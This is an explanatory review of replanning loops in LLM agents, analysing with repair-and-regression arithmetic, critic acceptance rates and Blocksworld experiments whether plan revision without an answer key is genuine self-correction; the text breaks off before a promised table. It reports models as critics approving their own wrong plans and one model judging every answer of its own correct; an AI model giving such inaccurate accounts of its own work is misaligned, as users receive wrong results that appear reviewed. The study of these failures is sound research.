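# Replanning as test-time scaling in LLM agents: does repeated plan revision without an answer key produce self-correction?

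## What replanning is and what would count as self-correction

Replanning is the rewriting of a plan after seeing an earlier version of it, a critique of it, or the results of acting on it. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can draft a plan, criticise it, rewrite it and repeat this several times before answering, and its accuracy often rises with the number of rounds. The reason is disputed. The agent may be finding and fixing its own mistakes. It may also be benefiting from more attempts at the same problem, from new facts in the files and websites it works with, or from a correct answer that has leaked into the procedure.

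Some researchers use "replanning" more narrowly. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, applies the word to revisions of the high-level plan. It scores each revision by whether the new plan is closer to a human-written one and whether the agent then completes the task. The word also fits a revision made before the agent has acted, when the only new input is a critique.

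### The agent, the plan and the loop

An LLM agent works in a cycle. The model writes an action, such as a database query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software runs the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next action. The plan is part of that text and can be as simple as a numbered list.

Suppose a retail manager asks an agent which sales region lost the most revenue between the first and the second quarter. The agent has a file of orders, and its instructions name the columns: region, date, amount, status. It writes this plan:

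1. Load the orders file.
2. Add up the amounts for each region and quarter.
3. Compare each region's two totals.
4. Report the region with the largest fall.

The plan looks sensible and is wrong. The status column marks some orders as cancelled, and step 2 counts them as revenue.

In a replanning loop, this plan goes to a critic, a model call that judges a plan and may identify what is wrong with it. The critique might be that cancelled orders bring in no money. The planner then receives the task, the old plan and the critique, and writes a new plan that filters out cancelled orders before the sum. A stopping rule determines whether the new plan goes back to the critic or on to execution. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the same sequence as initial response, feedback and refinement in their critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, and add that some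 systems skip the written feedback and just ask for a better version. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a more minimal prompt, which includes the model's complete earlier solution under the neutral label "a previous attempt" but doesn't hint at whether it is right or ask for corrections.

Much depends on whether the loop stops after a preset number of rounds, when the critic approves, or when two successive plans agree. *REVES* (2026), which trains models to revise, defines the general case as up to K model calls, with a surrogate stopping rule when no reliable check of the answer exists. Stopping on approval risks false acceptance, in which the critic approves a wrong plan. In an extreme case from *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), the smallest model in the experiment judged its own answer correct on every question, so its loop never reached a second round.

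Using a fixed number of rounds has a different drawback, because it sends correct plans back for revision too. The critic might object that the manager surely wants averages rather than totals, and the revision would then make a sound plan unsound. Such a change is a regression, while a revision that fixes a wrong plan is a repair. Current models produce both when they review their own choices. In *SIRIS* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

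### Parallel and sequential scaling

Replanning is a form of test-time scaling because each extra round uses more computation when the model is run. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as improving a model's performance with additional, controllable computation while its weights stay frozen. In its notation, the answer is ŷ = F(f, x; c), where f is the unchanged model and x is the question. Scaling changes only c, the budget of samples, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or tool calls. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) separates methods a model learns in training, such as writing longer chains of reasoning, from methods developers apply from outside, such as a vote over several answers. Replanning can be either, since a developer can train a model to revise its plans or wrap a revision loop around an unmodified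 model.

There are two basic ways to use the budget. In parallel scaling, the agent works on the revenue question eight times without seeing its other attempts. Then either software returns the region that comes up most often (a majority vote) or a judge picks one of the eight reports. Each of these attempts is a resample. In sequential scaling, the agent sees its previous attempt when it makes the next one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) treated the two as complementary and found that the best mix varied with the difficulty of the question. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, use "sequential" broadly, for any lengthening of the agent's interaction with its tools, so their sequential runs include much besides plan revision.

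*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines the two. It draws N independent attempts, puts each through D rounds of continued reasoning, critique and correction, and then takes a vote without any checker. This takes N(1 + 3D) generations, so four attempts with two rounds each require 28.

*Beyond Self-Consistency* argues for looking back at failed attempts because they often contain correct intermediate steps, which independent sampling throws away. In the revenue plan, for example, three of the four steps were fine. But an earlier plan can also tie the next one to a bad idea, and a long task gives the agent many chances to make needless changes. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) tested both approaches on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web search and file handling. The plain agent scored 55.8%. It scored 55.2% with reflection at every step and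 56.4% with reflection only at steps with very low scores, while picking the best of four complete attempts reached 63.0%. The budgets were unequal, so these figures don't settle which approach is the better use of computation, but they do show that "more computation" is too coarse a description of what an agent is doing.

### Four sources of feedback

A critique has to draw on something, and the possibilities differ in what they can reveal.

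| Source | In the revenue task | Possible without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | The planner rereads its plan and notices the cancelled orders | Yes |
| Another model's judgement | A different LLM reads the plan and raises the objection | Yes |
| The environment | A query shows that one region records its amounts in cents | Yes |
| The answer key | A grader reports that "North" is the wrong region | No |

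Researchers divide this field differently. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) separates automated feedback into self-feedback and external feedback, which includes other models, tools, knowledge sources and metrics. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) studies only intrinsic self-correction, in which the only feedback is the model's own judgement, and found that reasoning got worse in that setting.

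The phrase "without ground truth" rules out only the correct answers, or a perfect checker that stands in for them. The agent can still gather other information. For example, a planner can run a query and find that one region keeps its books in cents, which it could not learn by rereading its plan. This is a legitimate way to improve a plan, but the improvement comes largely from the query. An experiment that combines queries with self-criticism without separating their effects does not show how much the self-criticism contributed.

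A signal is an answer key, rather than ordinary feedback from the environment, if it establishes whether the answer is correct. A database error doesn't do this. It shows that a query failed, but a query that runs without error may still add up the wrong column. A test suite that determines whether a program is correct is an answer key, even if the agent can run it like any other tool. *REVES* accordingly counts public code tests and the constraints of a puzzle as ground truth.

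The answer key can also affect a run when the model never sees the answer. An experimenter may use it to end the loop at the first right answer, which is called gold-label stopping, or to choose the best round afterwards. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports an apparent gain of 2.4 points at locating objects in images that depended on using the key to choose the best round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models were told only whether their first answer was right. All five did better than with unaided reflection, by 1.1 to 7.4 points, but most of them corrected answers flagged as wrong less often than the study's baseline for merely reshuffling answers. Without an answer key, a model must both notice an error and know how to fix it, and these are separate abilities.

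### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine is one of two methods from 2023 that established the usual form of the loop. A single model writes an output, comments on it and rewrites it using those comments, with no further training. All the feedback is the model's own judgement. Mirzaei counts seven model calls for three rounds.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system closer to a working agent. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a self-reflection model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the actor reads its last few notes before it tries again. In one published run from AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then walks to desk 2 and tries in vain to switch the lamp on. The self-reflection model writes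 that the agent should have looked for the lamp first, and records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial the agent goes to desk 1, again takes the mug first, and succeeds. It visibly uses the lamp's location, which came from the environment, but not the lesson about the order of steps.

Reflexion's evaluator differs from task to task, so its results have to be interpreted separately. In AlfWorld, the evaluator was either an LLM judge or a simple rule (reflect after repeating an action without effect, or after more than 30 actions), and the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks with the rule. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and reported success or failure. Shinn and colleagues stress that the agent was never given the right answer, but it was told whether its own answer was correct. Kamoi and colleagues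 therefore class this test as unrealistic, because that feedback isn't available in ordinary use. Plain retries solved none of the questions that the baseline agents had first failed, so retrying alone does not explain Reflexion's gain.

For programming, the agent wrote and ran its own tests, which needs no answer key. Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of testing and reflection separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. A single attempt solved 60%. Reflection without tests solved 52%, tests without reflection 60%, and the two together 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four programs, so the results are suggestive at best. They fit the idea that written reflection helps when it is based on evidence and does harm when the model must guess whether anything is wrong.

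### A working definition

Self-correction is genuine if, given a wrong plan, seeing that plan and its critique makes a right plan more likely than a fresh attempt of equal cost would, and if no correct answer guides the loop. As an inequality:

P(right plan | task, wrong plan, critique) > P(right plan | task, fresh attempts at the same cost)

An evaluator may use the answer key after the run to sort right plans from wrong ones, but neither the agent nor the stopping rule may use it during the run.

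A hypothetical example shows how this differs from counting improvements. An agent plans 100 tasks and gets 60 right. Its loop then repairs 10 of the 40 wrong plans and spoils 2 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. Suppose the same agent also makes fresh attempts at the 40 failed tasks, with the same amount of compute, and gets 12 right. Revising the wrong plans after a critique succeeded 25% of the time, while starting again succeeded 30% of the time, so the eight-point gain is not evidence of self-correction. The comparison has to use the same 40 tasks because the tasks an agent fails tend to be harder than average. The spoiled plans should be counted separately, because a loop can repair more plans than fresh attempts would and still lose accuracy by spoiling right ones.

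A fair comparison between replanning and a fresh attempt requires equal information as well as equal compute. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair when the correction stage has a resource, such as a search engine, that the first attempt could also have used. If a query during the loop shows that one region reports in cents, the fresh attempt should include that information from the start, because otherwise the comparison measures the value of the query.

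Only a comparison with fresh attempts shows whether the critique added anything, because some wrong plans will come right on any second try. Li and colleagues saw individual tasks flip between solved and unsolved when they reran agents with different budgets, partly because the agents do not behave the same way twice. One could object that this standard is too strict, since a model that spots the cancelled orders and adds a filter has corrected itself in any ordinary sense, whether or not a second draft would have included the filter anyway. Kamoi and colleagues themselves distinguish between whether revision improves on the first answer and whether it beats other methods. Without the comparison, though, a correction cannot be told apart from an improvement that happened by chance.

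For the same reason, a rising accuracy curve is weak evidence of self-correction. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% in one attempt and 68.8% when it could see its failed program and the test output, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from self-repair. But it solved 74.9% with the same number of retries when it saw neither. At 7 billion parameters, the two retry conditions were statistically tied. Accuracy could not fall with more retries in this experiment, because a task counted as solved once any attempt had passed. The tests also decided when to retry, so every condition relied on an answer key. The comparison between conditions is still valid because the key helped them all equally.

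When nobody checks an agent's work, whether a gain from replanning carries over from the laboratory depends on what produced it. A gain that relies on gold labels to stop the loop at the right moment disappears, because the retail manager asked the question without knowing the answer. If the gain comes from extra attempts, a vote over independent reports may achieve it with a simpler system. If it comes from queries, better access to the data is worth more than another round of criticism. If the critic approves too easily, the manager receives a wrong report that has passed three rounds of review, which may well make it more persuasive than an unreviewed one.

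## A simple model of repeated revision

A short piece of arithmetic describes how accuracy changes when a revision loop repeats. Let a be the share of problems for which the agent has a right plan at the start of a round. During the round, each wrong plan has a chance c of becoming right (a repair) and each right plan has a chance r of becoming wrong (a regression). The right plans at the end are the ones that survived plus the ones that the round repaired:

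a′ = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

Suppose an agent starts with 50 right plans out of 100, repairs 20% of the wrong ones each round and spoils 5% of the right ones. The first round repairs 10 plans and spoils 2.5 on average, so accuracy rises to 57.5%. The next two rounds bring it to 63.1% and 67.3%. The gains shrink because fewer wrong plans remain to repair and more right ones are at risk. They stop when repairs and regressions balance, which happens at

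a* = c / (c + r)

or 80% in this example. Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation gives a′ − a* = (1 − c − r)(a − a*). The gap to the limit therefore shrinks by the same factor each round, here 0.75, from 30 points to 22.5, 16.9 and 12.7.

If r rises to 0.20 and c stays the same, the first round repairs 10 plans and spoils 10. Accuracy stays at 50% however long the loop runs, although a fifth of the plans switch between right and wrong in each round.

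The limit depends only on c and r, so a loop that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open models that revised their answers without outside feedback. The table compares two of the results, on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages). Its last row applies the formula for a* to the measured rates.

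| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate, c | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Regression rate, r | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy after one revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Implied limit, c/(c + r) | 65% | 87% |

The larger model repaired wrong answers at the same rate and changed right answers to wrong ones far less often, yet it lost accuracy because its starting accuracy was above its limit. A round helps only if the repair rate c exceeds the regression rate r multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before the round. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier grows steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, even repairing every wrong answer would not make up for a regression rate above about 5%.

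A change in accuracy is not enough to determine how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong. In a well-known test of GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems, one round of unaided revision reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that the model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right ones wrong.

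Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated c and r from a single revision, predicted the rest of the curve and then ran five rounds. The predictions followed the measured curves closely. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values between 0% and 100%, every run approached the same limit. But their set-up suits the theory, because the prompt just repeated the question and the model saw only its latest answer, so no record of earlier attempts and critiques could build up and change the rates. Even then, the rates are constant only if every wrong answer is equally likely to be repaired.

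### Resampling as a special case

Resampling fits the same equation. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p whatever came before, a wrong plan becomes right with probability p and a right plan becomes wrong with probability 1 − p. Setting c = p and r = 1 − p gives

a′ = ap + (1 − a)p = p

so accuracy goes to p in one step and stays there.

The agent in the first example repaired 20% of its wrong plans after a critique. If all the problems are equally hard, a fresh attempt would have succeeded on 50% of them, so the agent fails the test for self-correction. Its accuracy still climbs towards 80% because it keeps 95% of its right plans, whereas resampling would keep half.

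Guessing alone can also produce a respectable repair rate. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* notes that on questions with four options, a model that discards its old answer and guesses among the other three repairs 33.3% of its errors. If the model does this with every answer, it also replaces every right answer with a wrong one, and accuracy in the recursion converges to 25%, the same as blind guessing.

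More attempts raise accuracy only if there is a way to choose among them, such as a majority vote. With two possible answers and a probability p = 0.60 that each attempt is right, a vote over three independent attempts is right 64.8% of the time. With p = 0.40, it is right only 35.2% of the time, because the wrong answer is now more likely and the vote favors it. More generally, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that as independent attempts accumulate, the chance that the vote is right approaches certainty as long as the right answer is the most likely single answer, even if its probability is well below one half.

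### A critic that stops the loop

A critic is the other way to choose. Suppose it judges each plan and ends the loop at the first approval. After a rejection, the planner starts afresh and sees neither the old plan nor the critique, so this loop cannot repair anything. Let TPR be the rate at which the critic accepts right plans and FPR the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, which is its rate of false acceptance. A fresh plan is right and accepted with probability p·TPR, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The accuracy of accepted plans is therefore

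p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose a planner is right 40% of the time, and a critic has a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.54. Out of 1,000 plans, the critic accepts 392 of the 400 right ones and 324 of the 600 wrong ones. About 55% of the accepted plans are right, a gain of 15 percentage points that comes entirely from filtering, since no plan was improved.

In this model, accuracy rises with the number of rounds, just as it would with self-correction. If the loop returns its latest plan when the budget runs out, accuracy is 40% with no retries, 50.6% with one, 53.6% with two and 54.4% with three. An LLM that criticised its own plans for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, reached a similar 55%, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it repaired any of them.

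The critic in this example is poor, since it approves more than half of all wrong plans, but it still helps because it approves right plans more often. Filtering multiplies the odds that a plan is right by TPR/FPR, which is about 1.8 here. A critic that approves right and wrong plans at the same rate leaves accuracy at p, however strict it is. More attempts do not raise the accuracy ceiling. Reaching 90% accuracy with this planner would require a critic that approves only about 7% of wrong plans.

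Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer programs. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The benchmark's ordinary unit tests served as the critic, and a larger hidden test suite determined which accepted programs were correct. The unit tests accepted more incorrect programs from weaker models. For many of these models, the accuracy of accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so even unlimited retries could not match GPT-4o.

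With a perfect checker, FPR is zero, so the loop never turns a right plan into a wrong one and the ceiling disappears. The recursion becomes a_t = 1 − (1 − c)^t(1 − a₀), which approaches 100% as t grows if c is above zero. Yang and colleagues confirmed this curve by stopping each run at the first right answer. This is gold-label stopping, so their result applies to loops that have an answer key.

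The theory in *REVES* also assumes a loop that stops at its first verified success. Its transfer theorem asks whether a model that gets better at plain sequential revision also gets better inside other methods that revise earlier attempts, such as tree search. Two conditions apply. The other method must visit every situation that plain revision visits, at least 1/C times as often. Training must also not lower the chance of success on the next try in any situation the other method visits. Then

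gain of the other method ≥ (gain of plain revision)/C − D

where D measures how far training changes which situations the two methods run into. The paper describes this bound as conditional, and rightly so. If C or D is large, the right-hand side can be negative, and the theorem then promises no improvement.

A second proof in the same paper shows that success under a perfect checker is weak evidence of correction. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers. One model always repeats the same guess, while another guesses at random each time. Both are right 25% of the time in a single attempt. With four attempts and a perfect checker, the repeater stays at 25% and the random guesser reaches 68%, even though its guesses don't depend on its earlier answers.

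### Unequal difficulty, shared errors and changing rates

Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes both formulas too optimistic. Suppose there are 50 wrong plans, and a revision succeeds with probability 38% on half of them and 2% on the other half. Ignoring regressions, the first round repairs 20% of the plans. Most of those are easier ones, so the second round repairs only 16% of the remaining wrong plans, and the third 12%. A forecast based on the first round would therefore be too high, even though the agent hasn't changed.

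Filtering has the same weakness. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval by treating 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. Their critic accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The average chance of success per attempt is 56%. Putting that average into the filtering formula gives an accuracy of 84% for accepted programs, but calculating it separately for easy and hard problems gives 72% overall.

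The difference arises because a rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, so a program accepted after more rejections is less likely to be right. With these values, a program that the critic accepts is right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with no penalty for computation.

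Differences in difficulty also limit how well measured rates apply to new tasks. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. Overall repair and regression rates predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of difficulty stayed the same. When the new problems all came from a single difficulty level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A stronger model may not have a higher repair rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models make deeper errors that are harder to correct than the shallow errors weak models make.

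Errors can also be correlated. In a vote on the retail manager's question about lost revenue, eight attempts are little better than one if nearly all of them count cancelled orders. When a critic rereads plans, correlated errors can remove most of the benefit. Suppose the loop with p = 0.40 continues after an approval, so that the critic judges the current plan again in every round and the planner replaces any plan the critic rejects. If the critic's errors are independent across rounds, c = p(1 − FPR) = 0.184, r = (1 − p)(1 − TPR) = 0.012, and the limit c/(c + r) is 94%. The same planner and critic reach 55% when the loop stops at the first approval.

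The high figure depends on the critic having a new, independent 46% chance of catching the same wrong plan each time it checks. If the critic always gives the same verdict on the same plan, the first plan it accepts is final and accuracy returns to 55%. Real critics presumably fall between these two cases, and there is reason to expect a model to repeat its oversights when it judges its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a blind spot averaging 64.5% for errors in a model's own output, of a kind the models could correct in text from elsewhere. Adding "Wait" after the faulty output prompted many of the missing corrections, so the models had the ability to make them but the ordinary procedure did not trigger it.

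Finally, c and r can change from round to round as the planner reads more. Extra material in the prompt may do harm even when it is meant to help. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it read only the task and the program, and 100 when it also read material from a second model. Wording matters too, as Zhang found across 11 models on BoolQ, where more forceful instructions to change an answer increased regressions more than repairs.

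Later rounds may also add little. In runs of up to five passes, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found that the information gained fell to almost nothing after the first revision. This conflicts with the steady rates that Yang and colleagues measured, but their model received only its latest answer, and their main evidence that the rates stay constant comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. An agent that keeps every earlier plan and critique in context is further from those conditions. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which applies the recursion to teams of agents, treats the long-run limit as an extrapolation that holds only if the rates never change. The formula is safest when used to describe rounds that have already been measured.

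### Debate among copies of a model

Multi-agent debate is a revision loop in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change the copies' expected accuracy.

Their model works like an urn of tickets. An agent might start with three tickets for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round it adds one ticket for every answer it sees. If it sees five answers from agents like itself, three of the new tickets will be right on average, and it ends up with six right tickets out of ten. In general, an agent with A tickets that reads n answers has an expected new belief of

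(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

A quantity with this property is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. Individual debates move towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average. The theorem requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition at the start.

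The experiments match the theorem. Over several rounds of debate, the average accuracy of five agents barely changed. Choi and colleagues also compared final answers on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a majority vote over the agents' initial answers 76.9%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also used less compute, since it skipped the debate.

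The proof's weak point is its assumption that agents only count answers. A model that reads the arguments might recognize a sound one, so one good answer could outweigh four bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the theorem with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting if at least one early answer fits the truth better than any alternative. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same kind of upward drift by adding a private critique that favours the right answer, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets it by adding confidence scores that tend to be higher for right answers.

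These results are consistent with the theorem because each introduces a signal correlated with being right. The dispute over self-correction is about whether a model has such a signal. In the system built by Yoa and colleagues, a lead agent consults a peer only when it seems unsure. Their guarantee that this raises accuracy assumes that a good answer from a peer helps the leader, and that consulting does no harm on average when no peer has one. In the recursion, these assumptions correspond to useful repairs and limited regressions.

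Choi and colleagues tested how much an agent could gain by protecting its right answers. When they used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, five rounds of debate raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%. Without the key, letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority gave 75.2%, and having them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time gave 75.8%. Both versions improved on ordinary debate but remained below the 76.9% that the same model achieved by voting once.

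## Experiments on puzzles where every plan can be checked

A loop that repairs its plans and a loop that only filters them can reach the same accuracy. They are easier to tell apart on puzzles with complete written rules, because a computer can check every plan the loop produces. Most experiments of this kind use Blocksworld, a long-standing test problem in planning research.

### Blocksworld and its validator

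In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they match a goal arrangement. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand picks up a block from the table but unstacks it from another block, and confusing the two invalidates a plan.

Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts it changes. The hand can pick up block A only if the hand is empty, A is on the table, and nothing is on top of A. Afterwards the hand holds A, and A is no longer on the table. Researchers write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the types of object and the actions, and a second gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular problem (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

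A plan fails if an action's preconditions are false when it is due to be carried out, or if the final state does not meet the goal. VAL, the standard plan validator, checks for both faults. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's preconditions, applies the action's effects, and then compares the final state with the goal. It needs no reference solution, which is important because a problem can have many correct plans.

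The table below applies this check to a plan from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), with the blocks relabelled A to E. At the start, D, A, B and E are stacked in that order from bottom to top, and C is alone on the table. The goal is to have B on E, C on B, and A on D.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Towers afterwards (bottom to top) |
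|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack E from B | True | D-A-B, C; hand holds E |
| 2 | Put down E | True | D-A-B, C, E |
| 3 | Unstack B from A | True | D-A, C, E; hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on E | True | D-A, C, E-B |
| 5 | Pick up C | True | D-A, E-B; hand holds C |
| 6 | Stack C on B | True | D-A, E-B-C |
| 7 | Pick up A | False: A is on D, not on the table | The plan fails here |
| 8 | Stack A on D | Not reached | |

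The first six actions of the model's third draft already reach the goal. The plan is wrong only because it then tries to pick up A, which was in the right place from the beginning. Acting as its own critic, the model found the fault at step 7, and its fourth draft replaced "pick up A" with "unstack A from D". The new plan takes A off D and puts it straight back, which is unnecessary but valid, so the revision fixed the plan.

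In an experiment, the loop runs on the model's written verdicts alone, and researchers check the final plans with VAL afterwards. They can also run the loop again with VAL as the critic. Because VAL makes no mistakes, the difference between the two results measures how much the model's bad critiques hurt performance, and any failures that remain with VAL as the critic come from the planner.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

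*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 as both planner and critic on 100 random Blocksworld problems. The planner's prompt contained the rules and one solved example. The critic's prompt contained the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, and its feedback could take any form. The loop ended when the critic approved a plan or after 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in a single attempt, 55% with itself as critic, and 88% with the plan validator VAL as critic.

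Of the 100 final plans, 45 were wrong, and the critic had accepted 38 of those, or 84%. It had also accepted 54 of the 55 correct plans. The 84% overstates how often the critic accepted wrong plans, because it covers only final plans. Every wrong plan the critic accepted became final, but the planner replaced most of the wrong plans it rejected, so they weren't counted.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the critic on individual plans. In a sample of 100 plans written by GPT-4, the critic accepted 17 of the 45 wrong ones (38%) and 53 of the 55 right ones. With these rates and a planner that is right 40% of the time, the filtering formula gives 63% accuracy among accepted plans without any repairs. The 2023 loop achieved 59% (54 right plans out of 92 accepted), so its gain is no evidence that GPT-4 repaired anything.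 Valmeekam and colleagues themselves suggested that the extra attempts might have contributed.

Stechly and colleagues also report a lower false acceptance rate, 18.6%, over 500 plans that include random and deliberately damaged ones. That figure is less reliable, because the errors they count on Blocksworld imply 82% accuracy, but they report 72%.

One of their published runs shows how the loop goes wrong. The goal was a tower of orange, red, blue and yellow, from bottom to top. GPT-4's first plan failed at its ninth action, which tried to pick up the red block from under the blue one. The critic rejected the plan, but for an imaginary fault two steps earlier. It then rejected the second plan for the right reason. In the third plan every action was legal, but the tower ended up in the wrong order (red, blue, orange, yellow). The critic approved it anyway, which ended the loop.

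### A correct critique compared with a fresh attempt

Valmeekam and colleagues used VAL as the critic on 50 problems and varied how much detail its feedback gave GPT-4. GPT-4 solved 74% when VAL reported only that a plan was wrong, and 86% when VAL also identified either the first error or every error. They concluded that detail makes little difference, but the 12-point gap is only six problems, too few to tell whether they are right.

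Stechly and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 problems and added resampling, with a perfect checker to pick out a right answer. They also tested three other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. Disguised Blocksworld, which researchers call Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names with misleading ones, such as "feast" or "succumb" for an action. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

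| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Majority vote over 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Revision, GPT-4 as critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Revision, told only "wrong" by a perfect checker | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Revision, told the first error by a perfect checker | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, perfect checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
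| 25 fresh attempts, perfect checker | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. On three of the four puzzles, 25 fresh attempts did better than any form of revision, which supports this conclusion. Fresh attempts also use far fewer tokens, because their prompts omit earlier plans and critiques.

Blocksworld is an important exception. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when it revised its plans using correct, specific critiques, compared with 68% when it made the same number of fresh attempts and 72% when it made 25. When it was told only that a plan was wrong, it solved 60%, so the advantage came from the description of the error.

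But GPT-4 could rarely identify what was wrong with a plan by itself. In the sample of its own work, 40 of the 45 wrong plans contained an action whose preconditions were false. As critic, GPT-4 rejected 25 of these 40, but it did not correctly identify the failing action and the unmet precondition in any of them. A loop with GPT-4 as critic therefore lacked correct descriptions of errors, the only thing that made revision better than resampling.

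On two of the puzzles, the critic made the opposite mistake, rejecting 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for disguised Blocksworld. The loop discarded those answers and often reached its round limit with a worse one.

The form of the question may have contributed. In one version of the prompt, the critic had to state whether the plan was valid before giving reasons, so it could not work through the actions first. When Stechly and colleagues had the critic think step by step before its verdict, its accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 87% to 99%, and the share of problems the loop solved rose from 3% to 32%. The loop made this large gain without an answer key, but better filtering could account for all of it. The change did not help on Blocksworld, where the critic accepted fewer wrong plans but rejected more right ones, and the loop solved 53% of the problems.

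### A critic that checks each action

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reached much more favourable results with models from October 2024. Their loop has the same overall structure as the one from 2023:

1. The planner reads the rules in PDDL, 16 solved examples, the problem, and all its earlier plans with their critiques. It writes a plan.
2. The same model then acts as critic. For each action in turn, it copies the preconditions from the rules, checks whether they hold, and writes out the state that results.
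3. The critic ends with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.
4. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops. Otherwise the plan and critique go into the planner's next prompt, up to a limit of ten revisions.

The last plan counts as the answer, and VAL scores it. In one version, the critic judges each plan five times and the majority verdict decides. The table shows the percentage of problems Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve steering a robot through rooms with keys.

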